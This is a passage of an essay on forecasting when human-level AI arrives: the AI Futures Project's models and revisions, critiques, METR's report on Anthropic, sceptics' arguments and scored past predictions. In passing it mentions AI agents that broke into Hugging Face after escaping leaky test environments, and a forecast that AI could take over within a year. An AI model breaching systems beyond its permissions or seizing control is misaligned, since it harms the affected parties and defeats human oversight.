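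A laboratory with an AC could program any experiment almost at once, but limited compute would still restrict how many it could run. Progress would then depend on choosing good experiments and learning the right lessons from them, which the group calls "research taste". Eli Lifland, one of the main forecasters, estimates that the best researcher at a company gets about four times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher. An AI becomes a SAR when its taste matches the best researcher's. The time from AC to SAR is shorter if AI already has good taste when the AC arrives, or if its taste improves quickly as it becomes more capable.

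After that, AI with better taste can choose better experiments, which produce AI with even better taste. But good ideas also become harder to find. The model compares these effects by how long each doubling of research speed takes relative to the one before. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 70% as long as the last, all the doublings together take 20 months, so progress keeps accelerating until it reaches some physical limit. If each instead takes 20% longer than the last, the fifth doubling takes about a year.

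The group assumed roughly the 70% figure when it wrote "AI 2027". In the December 2025 model, the median figure for improvements in taste alone was 120%, and successive doublings got faster in only 38% of simulations. Growing compute and better coding add some speed, but the group says an intelligence explosion may still fizzle out. Lifland gave a 30% chance of going from an AC to superintelligence within a year, and 60% within three.

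### Whether each doubling comes sooner

The date for an AC depends mostly on how fast time horizons double and whether the doublings speed up. Kokotajlo and Lifland think they eventually must, because an AI that outperforms people at coding tasks of any length has an infinite time horizon, which a trend with a constant doubling time never reaches. In December 2025 Kokotajlo found that a constant doubling time would move his date for an AC from 2029 to 2034, with his other assumptions unchanged. If the constant doubling time was about four months, as recent models suggested, the date would be 2030.

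A simplified calculation shows why. It uses a 2,000-hour working year and starts from an AI that completes one-hour tasks 80% of the time.

| Horizon needed for an AC | First doubling takes | Wait if every doubling takes as long | Wait if each takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 months | 44 months | 27 months |
| 3 years | 4 months | 50 months | 29 months |
| 100 years | 4 months | 70 months | 34 months |
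| 1 year | 5.5 months | 60 months | 38 months |
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 69 months | 40 months |
| 100 years | 5.5 months | 97 months | 46 months |

The model behind "AI 2027" gave about 40% probability to a curve like the one in the last column. In June 2025 titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, examined its code. The critic, a computational physicist, later helped to find the error in the Forecasting Research Institute's scenario question. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes 10% less, n doublings take

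T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

months. However large n gets, the total never exceeds 10T. The authors' central estimate for T was 4.5 months, so the horizon became infinite within 45 months. An AI that began with a horizon of a nanosecond would still have passed a threshold of a trillion years before the end of 2029. Another user tried a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds in place of 15 minutes, and the full simulation, which also included other curves, still had its peak in mid-2026, although its median moved to 2035.

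The curve gives nearly the same date wherever AI starts, so it uses very little of what METR measured. titotal also objected that the authors had not justified the 10% figure or allowed for any uncertainty in it, and had barely tested the model against past data. One of their arguments for accelerating growth was that companies now release models sooner after training them, but this would make progress look faster than it really was, which is evidence against acceleration.

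Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They withdrew the argument about release dates, apologised for a graph that misrepresented the model's typical results and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They conceded that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but said that nobody had the data to test every important factor, and that leaving a factor out was also a guess. They said that even without built-in acceleration, their model gave superhuman coders more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. They thought it was still the least bad model available. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* partly supports them, arguing that in several places titotal demanded too close a match with past data.

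The AI Futures Project had a good reason to expect the trend to bend upwards eventually, but that reason did not establish when it would bend or by how much. Titotal was right on that question, which determined whether an AC would arrive in 2027 or several years later.

### Later in December, earlier in April and August

The group replaced the model in December 2025. With Lifland's central assumptions, the old model had predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than an AC, in January 2027. The new one predicted it in December 2031. About two of the five years came from giving AI a smaller role in speeding up research before it could fully automate coding. The old model had ignored that software improvements become harder to find, and a bug had exaggerated AI's help. titotal had criticised this part of the model too, but the authors had not examined that criticism closely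 and had said the results seemed reasonable. Three other changes added about a year each: slower growth in compute and staff, counting the compute that experiments need, and new estimates of time horizons and other inputs.

The forecasters' own estimates changed less than the model's, because they had already allowed for its possible mistakes. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder had been 2030 when "AI 2027" came out, and his median for an AC was now 2032. Kokotajlo's went from 2028 to late 2029. The group acknowledged that better modelling had changed its mind more than events in AI had.

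On 2 April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an AC from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Measurements of new models showed that the fast trend of the previous two years had continued, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an AC needed from three years to one, based on his personal impression of Claude Opus 4.6 rather than on measurements. In the table above, Kokotajlo's two changes bring the date forward by 13 months if doublings speed up and by 25 if they don't.

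By August the forecasters wanted to rely less on time horizons, since they could not agree on which horizon an AC would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two methods. One extrapolates an AI company's revenue. The other, which they preferred, extrapolates "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assumed that the gain, uplift minus one, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the gain doubled every five months and that an AC would mean an uplift of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast for an AC is May 2028.

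This method has a clearer endpoint, but its starting value is uncertain. METR had measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which it thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the forecast date to about May 2029.

Brendan Halstead published his own forecast for the first time. The median dates for an AC were now November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because all three methods had given him nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges in a note that the authors may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs.

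The group also said its dates assume AI progresses as fast as is technically possible. If governments or companies slow it down and an AC arrives in 2032, that will not by itself prove the forecast wrong.

### The November revision

On 5 November METR published its report on Anthropic. The company's score on an index of AI ability had been rising by about 15 points a year and was now rising by about 29, or 1.9 times as fast, according to the Chinese report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for 80% of the speedup, which would mean that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

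Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced that they all now expected a SAR in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of TED-AI arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected AI soonest, had given a SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. According to 凤凰网, he wrote on X that he felt fear, sadness and anger. The group called for a pause because it believed companies were not on track to align a SAR.

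The authors supported the new date with several separate calculations.

| What they extrapolated | Predicted arrival of a SAR |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste, at the recent rate of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The extra research speed gained with each point on the ability index | July or December 2027 |
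| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027, if software gains alone can keep progress accelerating |
| The AI Futures Model, using only simulations in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 | February 2027 |

These results agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because most rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's report about it. The calculation from research taste is the most persuasive, because it reaches a SAR by the end of 2027 even if progress only continues at its recent rate. But it depends on knowing how good AI's research taste is now, and METR's tests the same month found that models designed useless experiments for evaluating AI.

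The February 2027 date deserves the least confidence. The authors admitted that in August even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. To get the new date, they kept the few simulations that had been right about the acceleration and discarded the rest. This is sensible if the model is sound and something unlikely happened, but such a large surprise is also evidence against the model. Suppose someone was 90% sure of a model that gave the event a 4% chance, and put the other 10% on a rival explanation that gave it a 40% chance. After the event, the rival is slightly more likely to be right, because 10% of 40% is 4% and 90% of 4% is 3.6%. The authors looked for what had gone wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

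### Whether Anthropic's acceleration supports the new date

Two weeks later Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, withdrew some of his earlier support for METR's findings. He pointed out that METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in experimental compute. A company whose researchers are becoming more productive would be foolish not to let them run more experiments. In a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, twice the usual experimental compute makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, without extra help from AI.

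Tadepalli also doubted the large gains that Anthropic's staff reported. He calculated that if AI really made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI had asked its own researchers what they would give up to keep its newest AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their team's compute. Tadepalli calculated from this that the newest AI made each researcher about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. But this estimate leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave.

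Tadepalli's figures imply that progress is about 1.4 times as fast if the effects of compute and of AI's help multiply. That is within the range METR considered plausible but well below its central estimate. He expects the true gain from AI to be somewhat higher than the survey implies, which would close part of the gap.

This objection weakens forecasts that depend on AI speeding up its own development more than it weakens the calculation from research taste. Even if Anthropic doubled its pace by running more experiments, a SAR could still arrive in 2027 if the company keeps up that pace. But a company can't keep increasing its experimental compute faster than usual for long.

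His other main objection concerns TED-AI. METR studied progress in AI research, where a computer can check many of the results. A SAR might still need years of data and practice to become a top lawyer or manager, and METR's report contains no evidence either way. The forecast for TED-AI therefore deserves less confidence than the forecast for a SAR. It is also far earlier than the 2050 median of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, though those experts answered six months before METR's report.

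Davidson (2026) made a similar distinction within AI research. In *Updates from METR report*, he became much more confident that AI would soon automate the research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. He reasoned that researchers had already doubled their pace without running out of compute for experiments, which refutes economists who expected that limit to slow research immediately. It could still slow research later, when AI does far more of the work.

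In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%. He thought many people were correcting an earlier mistake, since METR's report should not have shocked them so much after Anthropic and OpenAI had spent months describing their internal progress.

### What a moving date is worth

Lifland's forecast has moved the furthest. In August his median for an AC was January 2030. In November he expected a SAR, which must also be an AC, in 2027, so his forecast had moved earlier by more than two years in under three months.

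A forecast can change a lot even if the earlier one was careful. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 15% chance and later, on new evidence, raises this to 60%. If the forecaster is well calibrated, 60% of the events that reach that level will happen. At most a quarter of the events that start at 15% can therefore reach 60%, because otherwise more than 15% of them would happen. Changes this large can still be fairly common, and a forecaster who never made one would probably be ignoring evidence.

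Changes to the forecasts would be more worrying if people could predict their direction, because forecasters who expect to move their date earlier next month should move it now. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compared forecasts by well-known researchers and found that most of those who changed their dates during 2025 moved them later, while everyone who did so between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. The AI Futures Project followed the same pattern, then moved its forecast earlier again in August and November. Three moves in one direction could easily be chance, but so many forecasters changing direction at the same time suggests that they react to the same few models and to one another.

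The reasons for the changes matter more than their size. The model's forecast moved by five years in December mainly because its authors corrected their work, so a forecast range in April 2025 should have been wide enough to allow for mistakes of that size. In November they changed their forecasts mainly because of a single report about one company, which had removed much of the most informative evidence before publication. Someone who has not seen that evidence can reasonably change their forecast by less.

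Lifland's 10% date changed much less than his median. In December 2025 he gave an AC a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027. By August 2026 his median had moved about two and a half years earlier, but his 10% date was still June 2027. A government preparing for the 10% case would have had the same deadline throughout.

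## Reasons to expect human-level AI later, and how past forecasts have fared

While the AI Futures Project was moving its dates to 2027, other well-informed people still expected human-level AI much later, or doubted that present methods could produce it at all. They point to the field's long record of missed dates, to abilities that language models may lack, to how slowly economies adopt new machines, and to the compute, data and robots that full automation would need. Since late 2024, forecasters on all sides have also made enough predictions with specific dates to check who has been right so far.

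### Seventy years of early dates

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. I. J. Good thought his ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive before 2000. All these dates passed without such a machine, and doubters suspect that today's forecasters are repeating the mistake.

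In 2012 Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third of the forecasters expected it 15 to 25 years from when they were writing. Experts and amateurs gave similar dates, and the newer predictions resembled those that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala found little evidence for the common joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to see it themselves. Their results are a good reason to ignore dates based on intuition, even from eminent forecasters.

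It is less clear how far the failures should lower the odds. Suppose somebody knows only that researchers have tried for 70 years, since the workshop that founded the field in 1956, and have not succeeded. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace covers such cases. After n failures, the chance that the next m attempts also fail is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

Counting one attempt a year, the chance of another 20 years of failure is 71/91, or 78%, which leaves a 22% chance of success. The rule favours success because it starts from even odds in the first year. If the first-year chance was only 1%, both 1s in the formula become 99s, and the chance of success within 20 years falls to 11%. That still just meets the 10% threshold that Holden Karnofsky used to justify Open Philanthropy's AI programme. The record of failure is therefore a reason to distrust confident early dates, but it does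 little to justify inaction.

The forecasts have also stopped moving back by a year every year, as they would if human-level AI were always twenty years away. Shane Legg has kept roughly the same date for over two decades, and AI researchers' estimate of the wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 24 in the 2023 one. Simon's other famous forecast was right about the result but badly wrong about the speed. He predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty.

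### What language models might lack

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with two colleagues for their work on deep learning. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist because he thinks large language models will not lead to real intelligence. His new company, AMI Labs, is working on "world models", systems that learn to predict how actions change the physical world.

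According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report of LeCun's October talk in Seoul, he pointed out that nobody has built a robot that can do a task without being trained for it, or a car that can drive itself anywhere, although a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice. He concluded that language had turned out to be easy for machines and the real world hard.

He also has an argument about data, which IT之家 reported on 30 November. A typical large language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens. At three bytes each, 20 to 30 trillion tokens come to between 60 and 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds up to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and roughly two megabytes a second travel along the optic nerve:

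16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

A small child has seen about as much data as the largest models read, and LeCun infers that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The arithmetic is right, but the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much a learner gets from them, because each moment of vision is nearly identical to the one before. People born blind receive almost none of those 115 terabytes and still grow up able to reason, plan and do mathematics. LeCun could answer that they learn about the world by touching it and moving through it, which language models can't do. That is a better argument, but it no longer depends on the number of terabytes. Developers also train models on images as well as text, and reward them for solving problems.

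LeCun accepts that language models are very good at programming and mathematics, which make up most of AI research. His objection is therefore much stronger against an early date for HLMI, which includes physical work, than against an early date for automated AI research. He may not expect a long delay either. The Financial News (2025) quoted him in Seoul the previous October as saying that large language models would be obsolete within five years and replaced by world models. The lack of world models would delay human-level AI only until somebody develops them, and his timetable for that runs to 2030.

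François Chollet thinks the important gap is in learning. He has complained that OpenAI set back progress to AGI "by five to 10 years" by drawing the whole industry into language models (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). ARC Prize, which he co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. People can solve all of the games, working out the rules and even the goal as they play.

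OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's previous model had scored 7.8%. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet said progress had been twice as fast as he expected and moved his forecast for AGI earlier. His revision is more informative than most because few critics name a test in advance and then change their minds when a machine does well on it.

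Astra's score rose to 99.9% when different software was used around the model, and Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, discounts the score for that reason. ARC Prize's standard software lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the other software also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. A person who forgot every unwritten thought between moves would also play worse, so the higher score seems a fair measure of what the whole system can do. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which matters because Chollet's definition is based on efficiency.

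The model invents a shorthand for each game, but *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅, objects that the model discards the shorthand afterwards, so its skill does not build up from one task to the next. Legg had identified the same weakness in December 2025.

Gary Marcus has argued for almost a decade that AI needs symbolic world models, meaning explicit descriptions of objects and the rules they follow. Astra's shorthand is a description of this kind. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the result "extraordinarily vindicating", but added that nobody knew how robust the ability was and that he expected plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. He may have been right that AI needs such models, but this does not support a late date, because OpenAI, a company he had long criticised, has already released a product that uses them.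 OpenAI has not explained how the system works, so outsiders cannot tell whether engineers built the ability in or it emerged from training.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accepts much of this criticism and still expects AI soon. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that models cannot simply take over office jobs because they lack basic learning abilities. Earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) moved his forecast to 2030 at the latest, because he now thinks that AI will soon match the best human researchers at AI research and that a year of automated research could supply whatever is missing. He and LeCun therefore disagree more about whether today's models can do the research that would fix their weaknesses than about what those weaknesses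 are.

### From the laboratory to the economy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a different objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Their argument allows for fast progress in the laboratory, but they expect delays afterwards, as companies turn new methods into products and then people and organisations change how they work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators insist on evidence. Narayanan defended this view against Daniel Kokotajlo in June 2025 on Bankless' *LIMITLESS* podcast, which summarises his position as that AI is powerful but ultimately controllable, and slow to reshape society.

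Some of the evidence from 2026 fits a later arrival of human-level AI. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on economic output or employment, as most forecasters expected. People used AI for about 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. 虎嗅 cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely than others to be hiring, although employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was 19% lower than expected. 虎嗅 also describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved time off too freely and lost $62,000 in four months.

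Sales of AI are growing much faster than the comparison with electricity suggests. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had annualized revenue of $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, 4.8 times as much as a year before. OpenAI and Anthropic alone passed $100 billion by July 2026. That is only about 0.1% of world output, but if revenue kept growing 4.8-fold a year, it would reach 10% of today's world output in about three years. By 2029, either the growth will have slowed a great deal or Narayanan and Kapoor will have been wrong.

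Even if they are right, slow adoption would delay only milestones defined by economic effects, such as Ajeya Cotra's transformative AI, and not HLMI or the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI, which depend on what machines can do. Slow adoption elsewhere also doesn't hold back an AI company that uses its own models for research, since it can adopt a new model the day training ends. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also did so without first being widely adopted.

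Narayanan's claim that people can control AI therefore matters more to an institute worried about disaster than his claim about speed. LeCun also thinks people can control AI. In an interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he called the summer's incidents "totally preventable" and blamed them on "leaky and horribly designed" test environments. They probably were preventable, but OpenAI did not prevent them, even though it is one of the companies best placed to do so.

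### Compute, data and physical work

Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, doubts that automated research can quickly lead to the automation of everything else. In a conversation with Kokotajlo published on 27 November (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), he gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He put the chance of an explosion in AI ability within three years at 10% to 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

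They disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers improve their own programs faster and faster while the supply of chips and of data from the real world stays roughly fixed. Erdil describes the result as perhaps ten years of progress in six months. At the normal rate in Anthropic's policy, effective compute grows ninefold a year, so ten years of progress multiply it by

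9¹⁰ = 3²⁰ ≈ 3.5 billion

If compute is fixed, all of this has to come from better algorithms. Algorithms normally improve threefold a year, and at that rate it would take 20 years. To do it in six months, researchers would have to improve algorithms 40 times as fast as usual without running out of ideas. METR found that the pace of Anthropic's overall progress had about doubled. That is strong evidence that AI speeds up research, but much weaker evidence that the pace can rise by another factor of twenty.

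Kokotajlo replied that today's limits need not last. Current systems need far more data than people do to learn the same thing, and he expects that weakness to disappear quickly once AI does all the research. Nobody has tested this, since no company has yet automated all of its research. Erdil's higher standard adds further delay, because full automation includes the work of plumbers and nurses as well as programmers. That requires robots, factories to make them and experience of the physical world, which better software alone cannot supply. Even so, he expects that during 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the video game store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

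In 2025, when Erdil spoke to Patel as a founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, he thought AGI was three decades away, or around 2055. Full automation is at least as hard as most versions of AGI, so he has brought his date forward by at least 15 years in less than two years. Erdil, the best-known sceptic about speed, now expects full automation seven years earlier than the average forecast for even HLMI in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

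Patel says the two men agreed about more than he had expected, including that civilisation needs a plan even if Erdil is right about the odds. A chance of 10% to 20% within three years is well above Karnofsky's threshold of 10% within twenty years. But Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, so the difference in probability still affects whether to accept MIRI's demand, though not whether somebody should be preparing.

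### How recent forecasts have scored

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence is a panel of experts that reports every five years. Its 2026 edition concluded that even five years earlier, few people had predicted where AI would be (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). Records of dated forecasts show more exactly who was wrong, and whether they expected progress too early or too late.

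Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people predicted how AI would do in 2025. Most were early in their careers and expected human-level AI soon, and the median forecast for HLMI was 2030. They predicted scores on tests including FrontierMath (very hard mathematics with answers a computer can check), SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software) and Cybench (tasks from hacking competitions). In October 2026, Todd scored a wider range of forecasts, including his own. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

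| Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 survey | FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% | Almost none |
| 2025 survey | SWE-Bench Verified score of 88% by the end of 2025 | 80.9% | Too fast |
| 2025 survey | Cybench score of 62% by the end of 2025 | 82% | Too slow |
| 2025 survey | Three leading companies' revenue at $16 billion a year by the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
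| 2025 survey | 2% of Americans name technology as the country's main problem | 0.6% | Too high |
| "AI 2027" | SWE-Bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| "AI 2027" | Largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion | Too slow |
| Todd | FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue at $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too slow |
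| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054 | OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026 | Too slow |

Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and that experts did somewhat better. His own FrontierMath forecast, made in August 2025, was more optimistic than most of his panel's. But the survey's enthusiasts had already predicted a higher score for a date a year earlier, and they were right.

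He gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also thought of test scores as rising by a fixed number of points. If a model's score doubles from 2% to 4% and keeps doubling, it reaches 64% after four more steps, while adding two points each time would give only 12%. But his review covers 18 months in which progress was unusually fast. Over such a period, the forecasters who expected the fastest progress will look best, whether or not they had good reasons.

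The largest miss was in mathematics. In September 2026, 21 months after the researchers gave a median date of 2054, OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. One early event cannot refute a median, but if the researchers thought the chance was the same every year and reached 50% in 29 years, they gave it only about a 4% chance of happening so soon. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. When the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted progress of this kind in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Todd himself had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027.

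"AI 2027", by contrast, predicted faster progress than has occurred. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July at about 75%. Todd, using the group's later work, gives 70% to 90%. Software repairs, company valuations and the amount by which AI speeds up programmers had fallen behind the scenario, while revenue was slightly ahead. At 65% of the pace, the scenario's 2027 leap from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75% it would happen between August 2027 and the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect the real dates to be somewhat later, because companies cannot keep expanding their compute and staff so quickly.

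The 65% figure is uncertain. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecast, although they published every judgement in a spreadsheet. They averaged over categories, whereas averaging over individual predictions gives 75%. METR's time horizons were growing at 104% of the pace in one version of the group's forecast and 66% of the pace in the version it first published, which contained an error. The grade also covers only 2025, for which the group could mostly extend existing trends, while the scenario's bold claim is about 2027.

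Leaders of AI companies have predicted advances too early. In April 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest person the next year, or within two years, and both dates have passed. Dario Amodei's dates for AI to write nearly all code were also too early. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders promise in six months takes six to 18. Applying the same factor to the company heads' five-year forecasts of AGI, which Kokotajlo and colleagues cited in April 2025, gives a range of 2030 to 2040. Todd derived his rule from short forecasts, so it isn't a reliable guide to long ones, but it shows that an error of months in a short forecast could become an error of a decade in a forecast of AGI.

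Forecasting well over one year is also weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. Epoch AI explains that someone may expect test scores to rise quickly and still think that AI has far to go, because the tests leave out most of what people do. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that, taken naively, the accurate test predictions put AI on course for HLMI in 2030, but people who gave later dates were about as accurate. Several of the group's staff ranked well, with Jonas Vollmer 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st of 413, but each had expected faster progress than occurred on the questions where they did worst.

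### What tests and proofs show

AI has scored 94% on FrontierMath, but those problems have known answers, and developers can train for problems like them. AI has also solved problems that nobody had solved before, and it cannot have memorised those solutions. Todd expected a wide gap between answering questions with known answers and finding something new, but in mathematics the gap turned out to be small. Marcus and his co-authors had attributed earlier proofs to rapid search and the recombination of known techniques. That may describe the new proofs too, but human mathematicians also work largely by recombining techniques. Any forecast that human-level AI would come later because AI could not produce original results in mathematics has now failed.

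Mathematics is unusual, though, because a computer can check whether a proof is right. A model can try thousands of approaches, discard the failures and learn from the successes. A shop owner cannot learn this way, because one bad decision about rent could bankrupt the shop. In METR's November tests, models also did badly on work that needs judgement. So the proofs are good evidence about AI research where results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, and weaker evidence about choosing what to study.

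Definitions of human-level AI widen this gap because they depend on what AI does worst, while news reports describe what it does best. An AI that surpassed all mathematicians and programmers but managed projects badly would not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's standard, which covers every desk occupation. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reached a similar verdict on Astra, calling it "proto-AGI" because the public evidence did not show human-level ability across real life or superiority at most valuable work.

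The article on 虎嗅 argues that disagreement over whether AGI has arrived proves that it has not, since nobody would still be arguing if it had. This does not follow, because the article lists four incompatible definitions of AGI, from OpenAI, Chollet, DeepMind and Anthropic, and people who use different definitions can disagree about whether any given machine qualifies.

### Who gains from an early date

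Companies can make a stronger case to investors, and safety institutes to donors, if they expect human-level AI within three years rather than thirty. LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "have an agenda to push", and he singled out effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much of the field's early funding. But he also called the warnings of Altman and Amodei "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If he is right, the warnings are hard to explain as a sales tactic.

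Kokotajlo conceded to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, that company leaders' predictions might well be hype, but he pointed out that many researchers inside and outside the companies believe them too. He had also risked his OpenAI shares to speak freely. Paul Christiano, whom OpenAI chose as a director of its Foundation in September, expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, which OpenAI's investors are unlikely to want. Money is therefore a poor explanation of these forecasts. Sincere forecasts can still be wrong, though, because people choose their employers, colleagues and reading, and those choices can reinforce what they already believe.

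Sceptics also have a stake in the debate. LeCun raised a reported $1 billion for a company that will be worth much more if language models are a dead end, and Marcus has spent years telling the public that language models are overrated. Erdil's interests are less clearly tied to his forecasts. In 2025 he expected AGI to take three decades while he was founding a company to automate all work. He now gives a much later date than Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the laboratory that employs him.

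The scores show roughly how large the bias is. Company leaders, who had the most to gain, were too optimistic by up to a year when forecasting about six months ahead. Superforecasters, who had little to gain, were too pessimistic by a larger margin. An investor would have done better adding a year to the leaders' dates than ignoring them. This comparison holds for test scores, code and revenue, where everyone could see the result, but nobody can yet use it to work out how much to add to a date for human-level AI.

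Money can also influence when a company announces that AGI has arrived. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once contained terms that took effect when OpenAI reached AGI, and a fixed period has since replaced them. At Astra's launch on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." When one of them asked whether this was a formal announcement, Brockman replied, according to 虎嗅, that the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a spiritual concept.
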